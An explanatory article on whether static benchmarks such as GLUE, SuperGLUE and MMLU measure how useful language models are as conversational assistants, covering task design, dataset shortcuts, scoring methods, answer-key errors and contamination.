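# Static language benchmarks such as GLUE and MMLU as measures of conversational assistants

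## What is a static benchmark, and what would it have to show about conversation?

A static benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers give to every language model in the same form, with no interaction during the test. The best-known examples are GLUE (2018), its harder successor SuperGLUE (2019) and MMLU (2020). All three predate ChatGPT, released in late 2022. People now mostly encounter language models as conversational assistants, and critics doubt that a high score on a static benchmark is good evidence that a model is useful in conversation.

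### One MMLU question and a follow-up

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, illustrate the doubt with a short dialogue. It begins with an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market, where investors trade existing bonds. The options were that the money supply would increase, decrease or stay the same, or that the purchase would affect the discount rate. The prompt ended with an instruction to output only the answer. In a second message, the user asked how this affects their daily life and requested three examples.

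Two models answered, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. LLaMA-13B is a base model, trained only to continue text. Vicuna-13B is the same model after further training on conversations, which makes it a chat assistant, a model that follows instructions and can carry on a dialogue.

Both models got the MMLU question right. Vicuna returned only option A. LLaMA wrote a full sentence saying that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply, which followed the instruction a little loosely but would pass if marked for content. In the follow-up, LLaMA repeated its sentence and then listed three effects on daily life. The first was increasing the money supply, the second was increasing the money supply and lowering the discount rate, and the third repeated the second but mentioned the money supply twice. Vicuna named interest rates, inflation and employment, and explained each in terms of loans,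 groceries and jobs.

The opening question needs one fact, and the right answer is among the options given. The follow-up also requires a model to work out what "this" refers to, apply the textbook fact to a household budget, and come up with three different things. An MMLU score covers only the opening question. Over the whole test, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0% and Vicuna-13B 52.1%, where random guessing would score 25%. The five-point gap is a real difference, but nobody would guess from it that one model can hold a conversation and the other keeps repeating itself. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions written by Zheng and colleagues, the same models scored 2.61 and 6.39 out of 10.

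GPT-4 did the grading there and also compared the two Federal Reserve dialogues. It preferred Vicuna's reply, describing it as relevant and accurate. A model that grades or compares other models' replies, usually without an answer key, is called an LLM judge.

Vicuna's reply was not entirely accurate, because it said that Federal Reserve buying could push up the interest rates on mortgages and car loans. Such buying normally lowers rates. Extra demand raises the price of a bond, and since the bond's payments stay the same, a buyer who pays more for it earns a lower rate. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its 2011–12 purchases of longer-term government bonds lists lower rates, including those on home mortgages, as the expected effect. CORE Econ's *Financing American government*, a textbook treatment, describes lower rates as the purpose of such purchases. Vicuna's reply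 is still far better than LLaMA's, but the judge missed its mistake about the exact subject of the question. The dialogue is also a single example that the researchers picked to make a point, so it shows that this kind of gap can exist but not how common it is.

### What goes into a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon of interest. Its example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers run only the task and the metric, then interpret the result as a measure of the phenomenon.

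A static benchmark has fixed questions, however the answers are scored. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) classify benchmarks in two ways: by whether the questions are fixed or new, and by whether the scoring uses known right answers or human preference. MMLU has fixed questions and known answers. Weekly programming contests also have known answers, but their questions are new. MT-Bench has fixed questions, including a fixed follow-up, but mostly no right answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type whatever they like and vote between replies from two anonymous models, so users supply both the questions and the standard for judging replies. Complaints about "static benchmarks" are often about scoring against known answers rather than about fixed questions.

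An objective task has a correct answer set in advance, so that a simple rule can score the response. The answer that the test's makers marked as correct is the gold answer. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) contains nine English tasks, eight of which are classification with fixed labels. In one, the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In another, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The ninth task asks for a numerical rating of how similar two sentences are. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. In both benchmarks, the test's makers fix every possible response in advance, and the model has to choose the correct one.

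*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, acknowledges that some researchers wanted to test models on the text the models generate. It says that such text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard metric, so MMLU uses multiple-choice questions, which are simple to score.

An open-ended task is one with many acceptable responses, such as writing, advice or explanation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example modelled on real requests to OpenAI: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." Nobody could write a complete answer key for that request, so a person or a model has to read the reply and judge it.

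The same paper explains why base models and chat assistants behave so differently. A base model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a web page. Following a user's instructions helpfully is a different objective. To train GPT-3 for that objective, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write example replies for it to imitate, then had them rank the model's own replies, and then trained the model to produce replies the contractors would probably prefer.

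A base model only continues text, but it can take a multiple-choice exam if given a few-shot prompt, which shows it a few solved examples before the test question. An MMLU prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on some subject. Next might come a question about how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, and so on up to 100, followed by four options and "Answer: B" (there are 76). After up to five of these comes the real question, and the prompt ends with "Answer:", so the natural next token is a letter. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D and counted the highest as its answer. A model can therefore do well on MMLU without writing a sentence. That was reasonable, since they designed the test to measure what a model had learned from its initial training on text. But the format suits LLaMA-13B about as well as Vicuna-13B,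 and a user typing questions into a chat window doesn't supply solved examples.

Closed answers are common well beyond these tests. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. More of the benchmarks accepted free responses than used multiple choice, but 81.3% used exact matching against a key for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

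### Four separate complaints

Critics tend to call static benchmarks "unrealistic", a word that covers at least four separate objections: the tests contain the wrong kinds of task, require selecting an answer instead of writing one, have a single turn, and leave out the user. Each objection could be true while the others are false, and each needs its own experiment.

The complaint about tasks is that benchmarks don't cover what people ask assistants to do. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that public language datasets do not reflect how people used their models. If people mostly want drafts, ideas and advice, then labelling film reviews and answering exam questions may test the wrong skills, even if the scoring is careful. Researchers can check this by comparing records of real requests with the contents of the tests.

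Having the model select from given options would be a problem even if the topics were perfect. Someone might ask what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but they would not supply four options, one of them guaranteed correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the options change the task, because the model only has to tell a correct answer from the wrong options, called distractors, rather than produce one. The way to test this is to keep the questions, remove the options and compare the scores.

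Another complaint about static benchmarks is that they test a single turn. Laban and Hayashi (2025) point out in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that researchers have mostly tested models on one message that contains everything the model needs, while real users often leave things out and fill them in later. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) still describes the static, single-turn format as dominant. The Federal Reserve dialogue is a mild case of what this format misses. Its second message depends on the first, but it is a complete request, and a grader can assess the reply to it separately. Laban and Hayashi call such conversations episodic and regard them as easier than a single request whose details come out bit by bit. A fair test of the complaint would give a model the same task all at once and in pieces.

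Finally, no person takes part in an MMLU run. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) describes the test as measuring the model in isolation. It distinguishes AI-alone accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly when given the full question directly, from user-AI accuracy, the share a person answers correctly after talking with the model. The two could differ because people leave out a detail, misread the reply, or believe something they should not. A borrower who trusted Vicuna on mortgages would have come away worse informed, which could not have happened if the model had given only an option letter. Chang and colleagues studied user-AI accuracy experimentally by giving people MMLU questions and letting them consult a model.

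Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. Without its answer options, MMLU would still have exam topics, a single turn and no user. MT-Bench adds a second turn, but it also has no user, because the follow-up is the same regardless of the model's first answer.

### The defence: a test need not resemble what it predicts

All four complaints assume that a test should resemble the activity it is meant to measure. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) makes this an explicit requirement. It rates benchmarks partly on whether their prompts and formats resemble genuine human interaction, and gives multiple choice as an example of an artificial structure.

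*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes an employer who gives job applicants a test with blocks. The employer does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but the score may still predict something the employer does care about. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test. The basic method for establishing it is to give the test, measure the outcome later, and calculate the correlation. The test does not need to resemble the outcome it predicts.

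Applied to language models, the defence is that MMLU can be artificial as long as models with higher scores turn out to be better assistants. Chandak and colleagues, who want to move away from multiple choice, accept that a flawed method could still rank models correctly, but they report that the ranking changes when the answer options are removed. Zheng and colleagues' results give the defence some support. They also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which scored 70.0% and 86.4% on MMLU and did much better than both smaller models on the open-ended questions too. Across that range of models, higher MMLU scores go with better assistants. MMLU is much less useful for distinguishing LLaMA-13B from Vicuna-13B, which have the same size and initial training and differ only in the training for conversation. A correlation could therefore be high across a mixed group of models and still be little help in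 choosing between two similar ones.

Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure, is a more demanding standard. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but anyone who claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. Likewise, a correlation between MMLU scores and user votes would be enough to predict that high-scoring models win more votes. Interpreting MMLU as a measure of understanding would also require ruling out other explanations for high scores, such as models having seen the questions during training. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence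 of construct validity.

Recent publications question even the predictive value of benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes success on benchmarks and value in deployment as systematically disconnected. Both statements are broad. The example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a coding agent whose working code still needed a lot of human repair, and coding is quite different from a conversation about mortgages.

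Testing the defence for assistants requires a criterion, meaning the outcome that the score is supposed to predict. It could be users' votes, an LLM judge's verdict, or whether people end up with the right answer. The choice matters because, as Cronbach and Meehl warned, the criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. In the Federal Reserve dialogue, for example, GPT-4 approved a reply that gets mortgage rates backwards, so a benchmark that perfectly predicted GPT-4's verdict would have predicted approval of a wrong answer.

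## What did GLUE and SuperGLUE ask models to do?

When GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) appeared in 2018, most language models were built for a single task. A research group would design a network for one dataset, such as a set of film reviews, train it on labelled examples and report its score on examples held back from training. Wang and colleagues complained that such models performed poorly on text from outside their own domain. They wanted a test that favoured models whose knowledge of English carried over from one task to the next. They built the main test from nine existing English datasets that researchers already regarded as hard and interesting, and put them on one website with one overall score.

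### Nine tasks and one score

| Task | Input | Output | Metric | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | A sentence from the linguistics literature | Acceptable English or not | Matthews correlation | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Positive or negative | Accuracy | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Two sentences from news | Same meaning or not | Accuracy and F1 | 3,700 |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Same question or not | Accuracy and F1 | 364,000 |
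| STS-B | Two sentences, such as headlines or captions | Similarity from 1 to 5 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 7,000 |
| MNLI | Two texts from varied sources | Second follows, contradicts the first, or neither | Accuracy | 393,000 |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Sentence contains the answer or not | Accuracy | 105,000 |
| RTE | Two texts from news or Wikipedia | Second follows or not | Accuracy | 2,500 |
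| WNLI | A sentence with a pronoun, and a version with a noun in its place | Second follows or not | Accuracy | 634 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines the share of pairs the model labels as paraphrases that really are paraphrases with the share of real paraphrases it finds. The Matthews correlation is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. STS-B's correlations measure how closely the model's ratings follow people's.

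CoLA and SST-2 give the model a single sentence. In CoLA, for example, a model should accept "She explained the answer to him" and reject "She explained him the answer" (invented examples). MRPC, QQP and STS-B test whether a model can tell if two texts mean the same thing. A matching pair in QQP would be "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to take up swimming as a grown-up?" (also invented).

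The other four tasks test inference or were converted into inference tasks. In one RTE item, a news sentence reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The model must decide whether this implies that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the sentence doesn't mention it, so the correct answer is no.

To prepare a model such as BERT, which has already learned from general text, for one of these tasks, researchers add a small classifier that outputs one of the allowed labels. They then fine-tune the model, which means training it on the task's own examples. Wang and colleagues deliberately included tasks with very little training data, because a model with no prior training learns little from 634 examples. They expected only models with knowledge from elsewhere to do well on all nine tasks.

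Researchers ran their system on the test items and uploaded its answers to the GLUE website for scoring. They could upload at most twice a day, which made it hard to tune a system against the answer key by trial and error. The test labels for CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had never been public. The site averaged the nine task scores with equal weight, so WNLI's 146 test items counted as much as QQP's 391,000.

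The team also made a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 inference questions by hand. They edited real sentences to bring out a feature of language, such as negation, and labelled each pair in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" implies "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but the second doesn't imply the first, because the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so counting shared words gives a model little help.

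The diagnostic score is a three-label version of the Matthews correlation and did not count towards the leaderboard. Wang and colleagues offered the set as a tool for analysing errors, not as a benchmark. Their best baseline scored 0.28, while six language-technology researchers who labelled a sample averaged 0.80.

### From 63.7 to 88.4

Scores on GLUE's main test rose quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GLUE's successor, gives a score of 63.7 for the strongest baseline that used neither multitask learning (training one model on several tasks together) nor any pretraining above the level of single words. A model using ELMo, which represents each word in the context of its sentence, scored 66.5, and a similar model with multitask learning scored 70.0. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2, both after pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled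 text. By early July 2019, the XLNet model had reached 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1.

Nangia and Bowman (2019) produced the human estimate in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowd workers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task, then took the majority vote of five workers on up to 500 test items. They called the estimate conservative, and the QQP results support that. BERT, trained on 364,000 QQP pairs, beat the workers by 89.3% to 80.4%. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched how QQP was labeled, so part of BERT's lead probably came from learning that dataset's labeling patterns. When they limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its average fell from 80.5, by their count, to 68.5. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT scored 83.5.

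Equal weighting also let a single task have a large effect on the overall score. At first no system could beat the 65.1% scored on WNLI by always giving the most common answer. Then several teams found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best result jumped to 90.4%. That gain adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average, more than twice the margin by which XLNet passed the human estimate.

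Models scored only 0.42 on the diagnostic set at that time, about half the human score of 0.80. That human score came from specialists, while the 87.1 came from crowd workers. The specialists' expertise probably doesn't explain the gap, because crowd workers later took a two-label version of the diagnostic set and their majority vote scored 0.77.

### Shortcuts in the inference data

Part of the explanation is that models could get inference items right without working out whether one text followed from the other. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple classifier to predict the label from the second text, the hypothesis, without seeing the first, the premise. This should be nearly impossible, since the label describes how the two texts relate.

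The classifier scored 53.9% on MNLI test items from the same kinds of source as the training data and 52.3% on items from other sources, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, an older inference dataset that GLUE's makers recommended as extra training material. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got similar figures with a different model in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their model did better than always giving the most common label on six of the ten inference datasets they tried.

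The clues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that was false. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The sentence that follows from it mentions at least three people, the possible one adds that she is providing for her family, and the false one says that she is not taking money. Across hundreds of thousands of items, habits like these turn words such as "not", "nobody" and "never" into signals of contradiction. Even "cat" signals contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the original photographs showed dogs.

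To test whether stronger models use clues in the data, Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores of three full models, which could see both texts, on items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and wrong. The best model scored 87.6% on the MNLI items the classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. The gap suggests heavy use of the clues, although 64.1% is still far better than guessing among three labels.

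In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models use another shortcut, which is to assume that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise. This usually works on MNLI, where 2,158 training items support the rule and 261 contradict it. In their test set, HANS, this rule and two narrower versions of it each give the wrong answer on half of the items that test them. For instance, "The doctor paid the actor" does not follow from "The doctor was paid by the actor".

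BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS items where a rule gave the wrong answer, it scored 16% for the general rule and 4% and 16% for the two narrower ones. Guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether the rules were right or wrong, so they were probably not following them. *UNMASK* (2026) reports the same pattern for BERT, with 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the items where the general rule fails.

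McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-style examples to BERT's training data. Its accuracy on HANS rose to almost 100%, while its MNLI score moved from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT's MNLI score was therefore almost the same whether it used the shortcut or had learned to avoid it, at least on these sentence patterns. The fix was only partial. When the researchers left some patterns out of the extra training, BERT handled some of them but failed completely on others.

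Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT model trained on SNLI hypotheses without their premises scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4. Hypothesis-only models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose writers were trying to fool a model. Multiple-choice options can also reveal the correct answer.

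### SuperGLUE and the need for a metric

SuperGLUE does not score models on MNLI. Wang and colleagues, largely the team behind GLUE, kept RTE and a new version of the pronoun puzzles in WNLI, then publicly called for other tasks and received about 30 proposals. A task had to test understanding of English text and be too hard for current systems, but solvable by most college-educated English speakers. It also needed public training data, a fairly simple format and a licence that allowed research use. The team tested BERT and crowd workers on the candidates and dropped tasks on which people did not outperform BERT by enough.

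Another criterion, which matters more for conversation, was that each task have an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgments of quality. Some text-generation tasks failed it because of problems with BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that a machine's text shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. For example, a gracious email declining an invitation could score lower than a clumsy one that happened to share more phrases with the reference.

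Keeping such tasks out was reasonable, since models can climb a leaderboard by exploiting a poor metric. But it meant that the suite favoured abilities that a program could score and neglected writing. The team also rejected QuAC, a conversational task in which one person questions another over several turns about a Wikipedia text, because its format was so unlike the others that researchers might have built special-purpose models for it.

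All eight SuperGLUE tasks have an answer key. The table below shows scores for people, for the best BERT baseline in 2019, and for the system that led the leaderboard in January 2021. That system was an ensemble (several trained models that pool their predictions) built from Microsoft's DeBERTa; the scores come from the updated text of *DeBERTa* (2020). Where a task has two metrics, the figure is their average.

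| Task | What the model has to do | People | BERT, 2019 | DeBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia passage | 89.0 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Decide whether a speaker or writer is committed to a claim | 97.4 | 87.6 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Choose the likelier of two causes or effects | 100.0 | 73.8 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark each suggested answer about a paragraph true or false | 66.9 | 47.1 | 76.0 |
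| ReCoRD | Choose the name missing from a sentence about a news story | 91.5 | 71.7 | 94.3 |
| RTE | Decide whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 79.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same sense in two texts | 80.0 | 69.5 | 77.5 |
| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100.0 | 64.3 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 71.5 | 90.3 |

When SuperGLUE launched in May 2019, BERT scored 18 points below people. Models closed that gap in about twenty months. A single DeBERTa model had passed the human baseline by 29 December 2020, with a score of 89.9, and the ensemble scored 90.3 on 6 January 2021. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that only the average had passed the human level. People were still ahead on five of the eight tasks, and without MultiRC they would also have led on average, by 93.1 to 92.3.

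The human score for MultiRC is doubtful. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that humans got 18.2% of the answers wrong, though each was only a true-or-false judgment. They suggest that the workers' pay, which nobody reported, may be the reason. Workers on ReCoRD earned $3.60 an hour. On most tasks, humans were also scored on only a sample of the test set, as small as 3% for BoolQ, while the systems answered every item.

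With better human baselines, models might have taken longer to surpass the human scores, but the suites would still have soon lost their usefulness. By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE and 23rd on GLUE. Both tests were saturated, meaning that the leading models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Even on the diagnostic set, the gap between models and people had nearly closed. Google's PaLM, a much larger model, scored 0.73 on the two-label version, compared with 0.77 for people.

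### A test of methods

Wang and colleagues built both suites to compare methods, especially ways of pretraining a model on general text and transferring what it learns to particular tasks. The suites did this well. GLUE scores rose from 63.7 to 88.4 as pretraining overtook the older practice of designing a network for each dataset. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how GLUE also became a general marker of progress for the field, partly because its makers presented a set of particular tasks as an evaluation of general language understanding.

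ChatGPT's results show how poorly SuperGLUE scores measure an assistant. Declerck and colleagues collected its scores on five SuperGLUE tasks, which it answered without being shown any solved examples. It scored 58.0 on COPA, where guessing gets 50, and was behind the 2021 DeBERTa ensemble on all five tasks. The comparison is uneven because DeBERTa had been fine-tuned on each task's own examples, a step that MMLU later dropped, while ChatGPT had not. But DeBERTa scored higher even though, once fine-tuned for SuperGLUE, it could only choose among the given answers and could not have drafted an email or taken a follow-up question.

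## How does MMLU work, and what does its score mean now?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) appeared in September 2020, when models had already overtaken the human baseline on GLUE and were close to it on SuperGLUE. Developers were training models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites, but Hendrycks and colleagues thought the existing tests failed to measure what models had learned from this text about subjects such as medicine and law. Those tests covered grammar, paraphrase and the kind of common sense that almost every child has.

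MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of 15,908 questions that graduate and undergraduate students collected by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exams and the Graduate Record Examination, a graduate school admission test. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with a few less academic ones such as marketing and nutrition. Each question has four options, with one marked correct. One law question asks whether an encyclopedia salesman can recover damages from a homeowner after he ignores a "no salesmen" sign, drives up to the house and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the driveway. Each option pairs a yes or no with a legal reason, so a model has to choose the right reason as well as the right verdict.

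MMLU uses multiple-choice questions as a compromise, because there was no standard metric for text that a model writes itself. A bigger difference from GLUE is that MMLU has no large training set. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that people learn law mainly by reading about it, and that fewer than 5,000 multistate bar exam questions were available. A model therefore sees at most five solved examples per subject, and the 14,079 test questions are, in principle, new to it. Without a large training set, a model also can't learn the question writers' habits from thousands of labelled examples, as BERT could on GLUE's inference tasks.

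### Chance, crowd workers and imaginary experts

Random guessing scores 25%. Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and GPT-3, the largest model tested, scored 43.9%. UnifiedQA, a smaller model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9%.

The expert score of about 89.8% is an estimate, as no panel of specialists took the test. Where possible, Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile score on the real exams the questions came from, which is around 87% for the medical licensing exams. For other subjects they made what they call an educated guess, and then they combined the results. The figure therefore represents 57 strong candidates, each answering only in their own subject, and the method isn't precise enough to justify the decimal place.

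Raw scores also overstate how much weak models know, because blind guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* = (score − 25)/75 when the score is in percent. GPT-3's score of 43.9% gives a *k* of about 25%, compared with about 13% for the crowd workers and 86% for the hypothetical experts. The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. But test-takers can often rule out an option or two, and some models beat chance without seeing the question, so the corrected figure is better treated as a rescaled score than as a count of known facts.

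GPT-3's average also obscured odd differences between subjects. It scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and it did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could complete a sentence listing the order of arithmetic operations, but it calculated (1 + 1) × 2 as 3. Asked how many chromosomes human body cells contain, it chose 23, the number of pairs, instead of 46, with 97.5% confidence. MMLU's accuracy score counts confident and hesitant wrong answers the same, though the difference would matter to a user who relies on an assistant's tone.

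### Three ways to mark the same answer

The original method gives the model five solved questions before the test question and takes the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer. GPT-3 scored lower without the solved questions, at about 37.7%.

This method ignores every other token, even one that is more probable than all four letters. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* gives the example of a model whose most probable next word was "Zygote". If the model had been generating text freely, it would have produced that word instead of a letter. Its answer was still scored as correct because the correct letter was the most probable of the four.

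A second method has the model generate text, then checks that text for the right letter, so "Zygote" scores zero. Chat assistants often reply with a sentence or a paragraph, so a program first has to extract the chosen option, and the score also depends on its extraction rules.

The third method scores each option in full. Researchers multiply the probabilities of the letter and every token in the text that follows it, and the option with the highest product counts as the model's answer. Long options tend to score lower, since each extra token multiplies the product by a number below one. Some versions correct for this by averaging over the number of tokens.

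These rules can give different results. In an invented example, the question is what honeybees make honey from, and each word or punctuation mark counts as one token.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text after the letter | Product | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pollen | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.61 |
| B. Nectar, which they thicken by letting water evaporate | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.84 |
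| C. Royal jelly | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.054 | 0.48 |
| D. Beeswax | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 | 0.33 |

The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.65, and the remaining 0.35 is the probability of the word "Bees". B is correct, but whether the model gets the mark depends on the scoring method, even though its knowledge of bees stays the same. Under the original method it gets the mark, because B is the most likely letter. If researchers compare the probabilities of the full options, A ranks first and the model loses the mark, only because the correct answer is longer. Averaging per token (the eleventh root of 0.150 for B, the cube root of 0.225 for A) ranks B first again. If the model writes freely, always taking the most likely next token, it starts with "Bees" and perhaps continues "make honey from nectar". A program that looks only for a letter marks this wrong, while a more lenient one that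 looks for words from the options marks it right.

Something like this happened in public in 2023. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a popular leaderboard on which Meta's LLaMA models had much lower MMLU scores than in Meta's own paper. The staff reran several base models using all three methods:

| Model | Most probable letter | Generated letter | Full option text |
|---|---|---|---|
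| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower when graded on the full text of the options instead of their letters, which put it behind Falcon-40B. The two weakest models did better on full text, scoring clearly above chance there but close to chance on letters, perhaps because they had not learned the separate skill of matching an answer to its letter. The scoring rule may not explain the whole difference, because the full-text prompt also left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

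The two letter methods agree closely here, probably because five solved examples are enough to teach a base model to answer with a letter. The makers of the full-text software later changed it to match the original method, but published MMLU scores were still hard to compare. To address this, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standard prompts, where readers can inspect every raw prompt and prediction. A gap of two or three points between two companies' scores may reflect only how each company ran the test.

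### Errors in the answer key

All the scoring rules rely on the gold answers, and some of these are wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject, and trace them to their original source where possible. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error.

In some of the faulty questions, the answer key marks the wrong option. Others have two correct options or none. A question can end up with none when someone cuts its options from five to four and removes the right answer. Other questions make no sense on their own, such as an econometrics question that refers to "equation 16" without showing it. In college chemistry, a faulty conversion from the source split some questions so that their last line became option A. The key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧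 L ∧ ¬C as wrong, although the brackets don't change the meaning.

Virology was the worst subject by far. Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, and the answer key was wrong for roughly a third of the questions checked. One faulty question includes a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Judging such questions takes some discretion, and the annotators' agreement on virology was good, at 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on virology as a whole, but between 86% and 93% on the questions without errors, so the original scores badly understated what these models knew about viruses.

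Rankings changed as well. Llama 3.1 405B went from 16th place in virology to a tie for first, although it had been only three points behind the top score. Some other changes can't be due to the answer key. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after faulty questions were removed. If the model had given the same answers both times, more than four-fifths of the questions would have to be faulty, and no subject had close to that share. A difference in how the two sets of answers were produced or read seems a likelier cause, which is again a problem of scoring methods.

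Because of the errors, a model that knew everything would score below 100%. Its score would still be above about 93.5%, because it would match the answer key on some faulty questions, either by luck or because their only fault was unclear wording.

### Had the models seen the questions?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without any gain in ability. Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs of it in GPT-3. A model that has memorised a question should predict its wording easily, so they compared how well GPT-3 predicted the wording of the questions in each subject with how many it answered correctly. Memorisation would have made the two rise together, but the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. They also pointed out that most of their sources put questions and answers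 on separate pages.

That is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the test on a large scale. But it is based on averages for whole subjects, so it could miss a modest number of memorised questions, and it doesn't apply to later models. Hendrycks and colleagues posted the questions and their answers online, where anyone collecting web text for training could pick them up.

The recheck of the answer key gave some indirect evidence that those later models had memorised answers. A model working from knowledge should do badly on questions with a faulty key, because the key would mark its correct answers wrong. In most of the seven subjects with the most errors, models did worse on the faulty questions. In professional law and formal logic, however, some did equally well or better, which Gema and colleagues suggest may be a sign of memorisation. But many of the law questions are faulty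 because they don't say which country's law applies, and a model that assumes US law will agree with the key without having seen it. The formal logic result is harder to explain without memorisation, because many of the gold answers are incorrect. Neither result shows how many points memorisation adds to any model's score.

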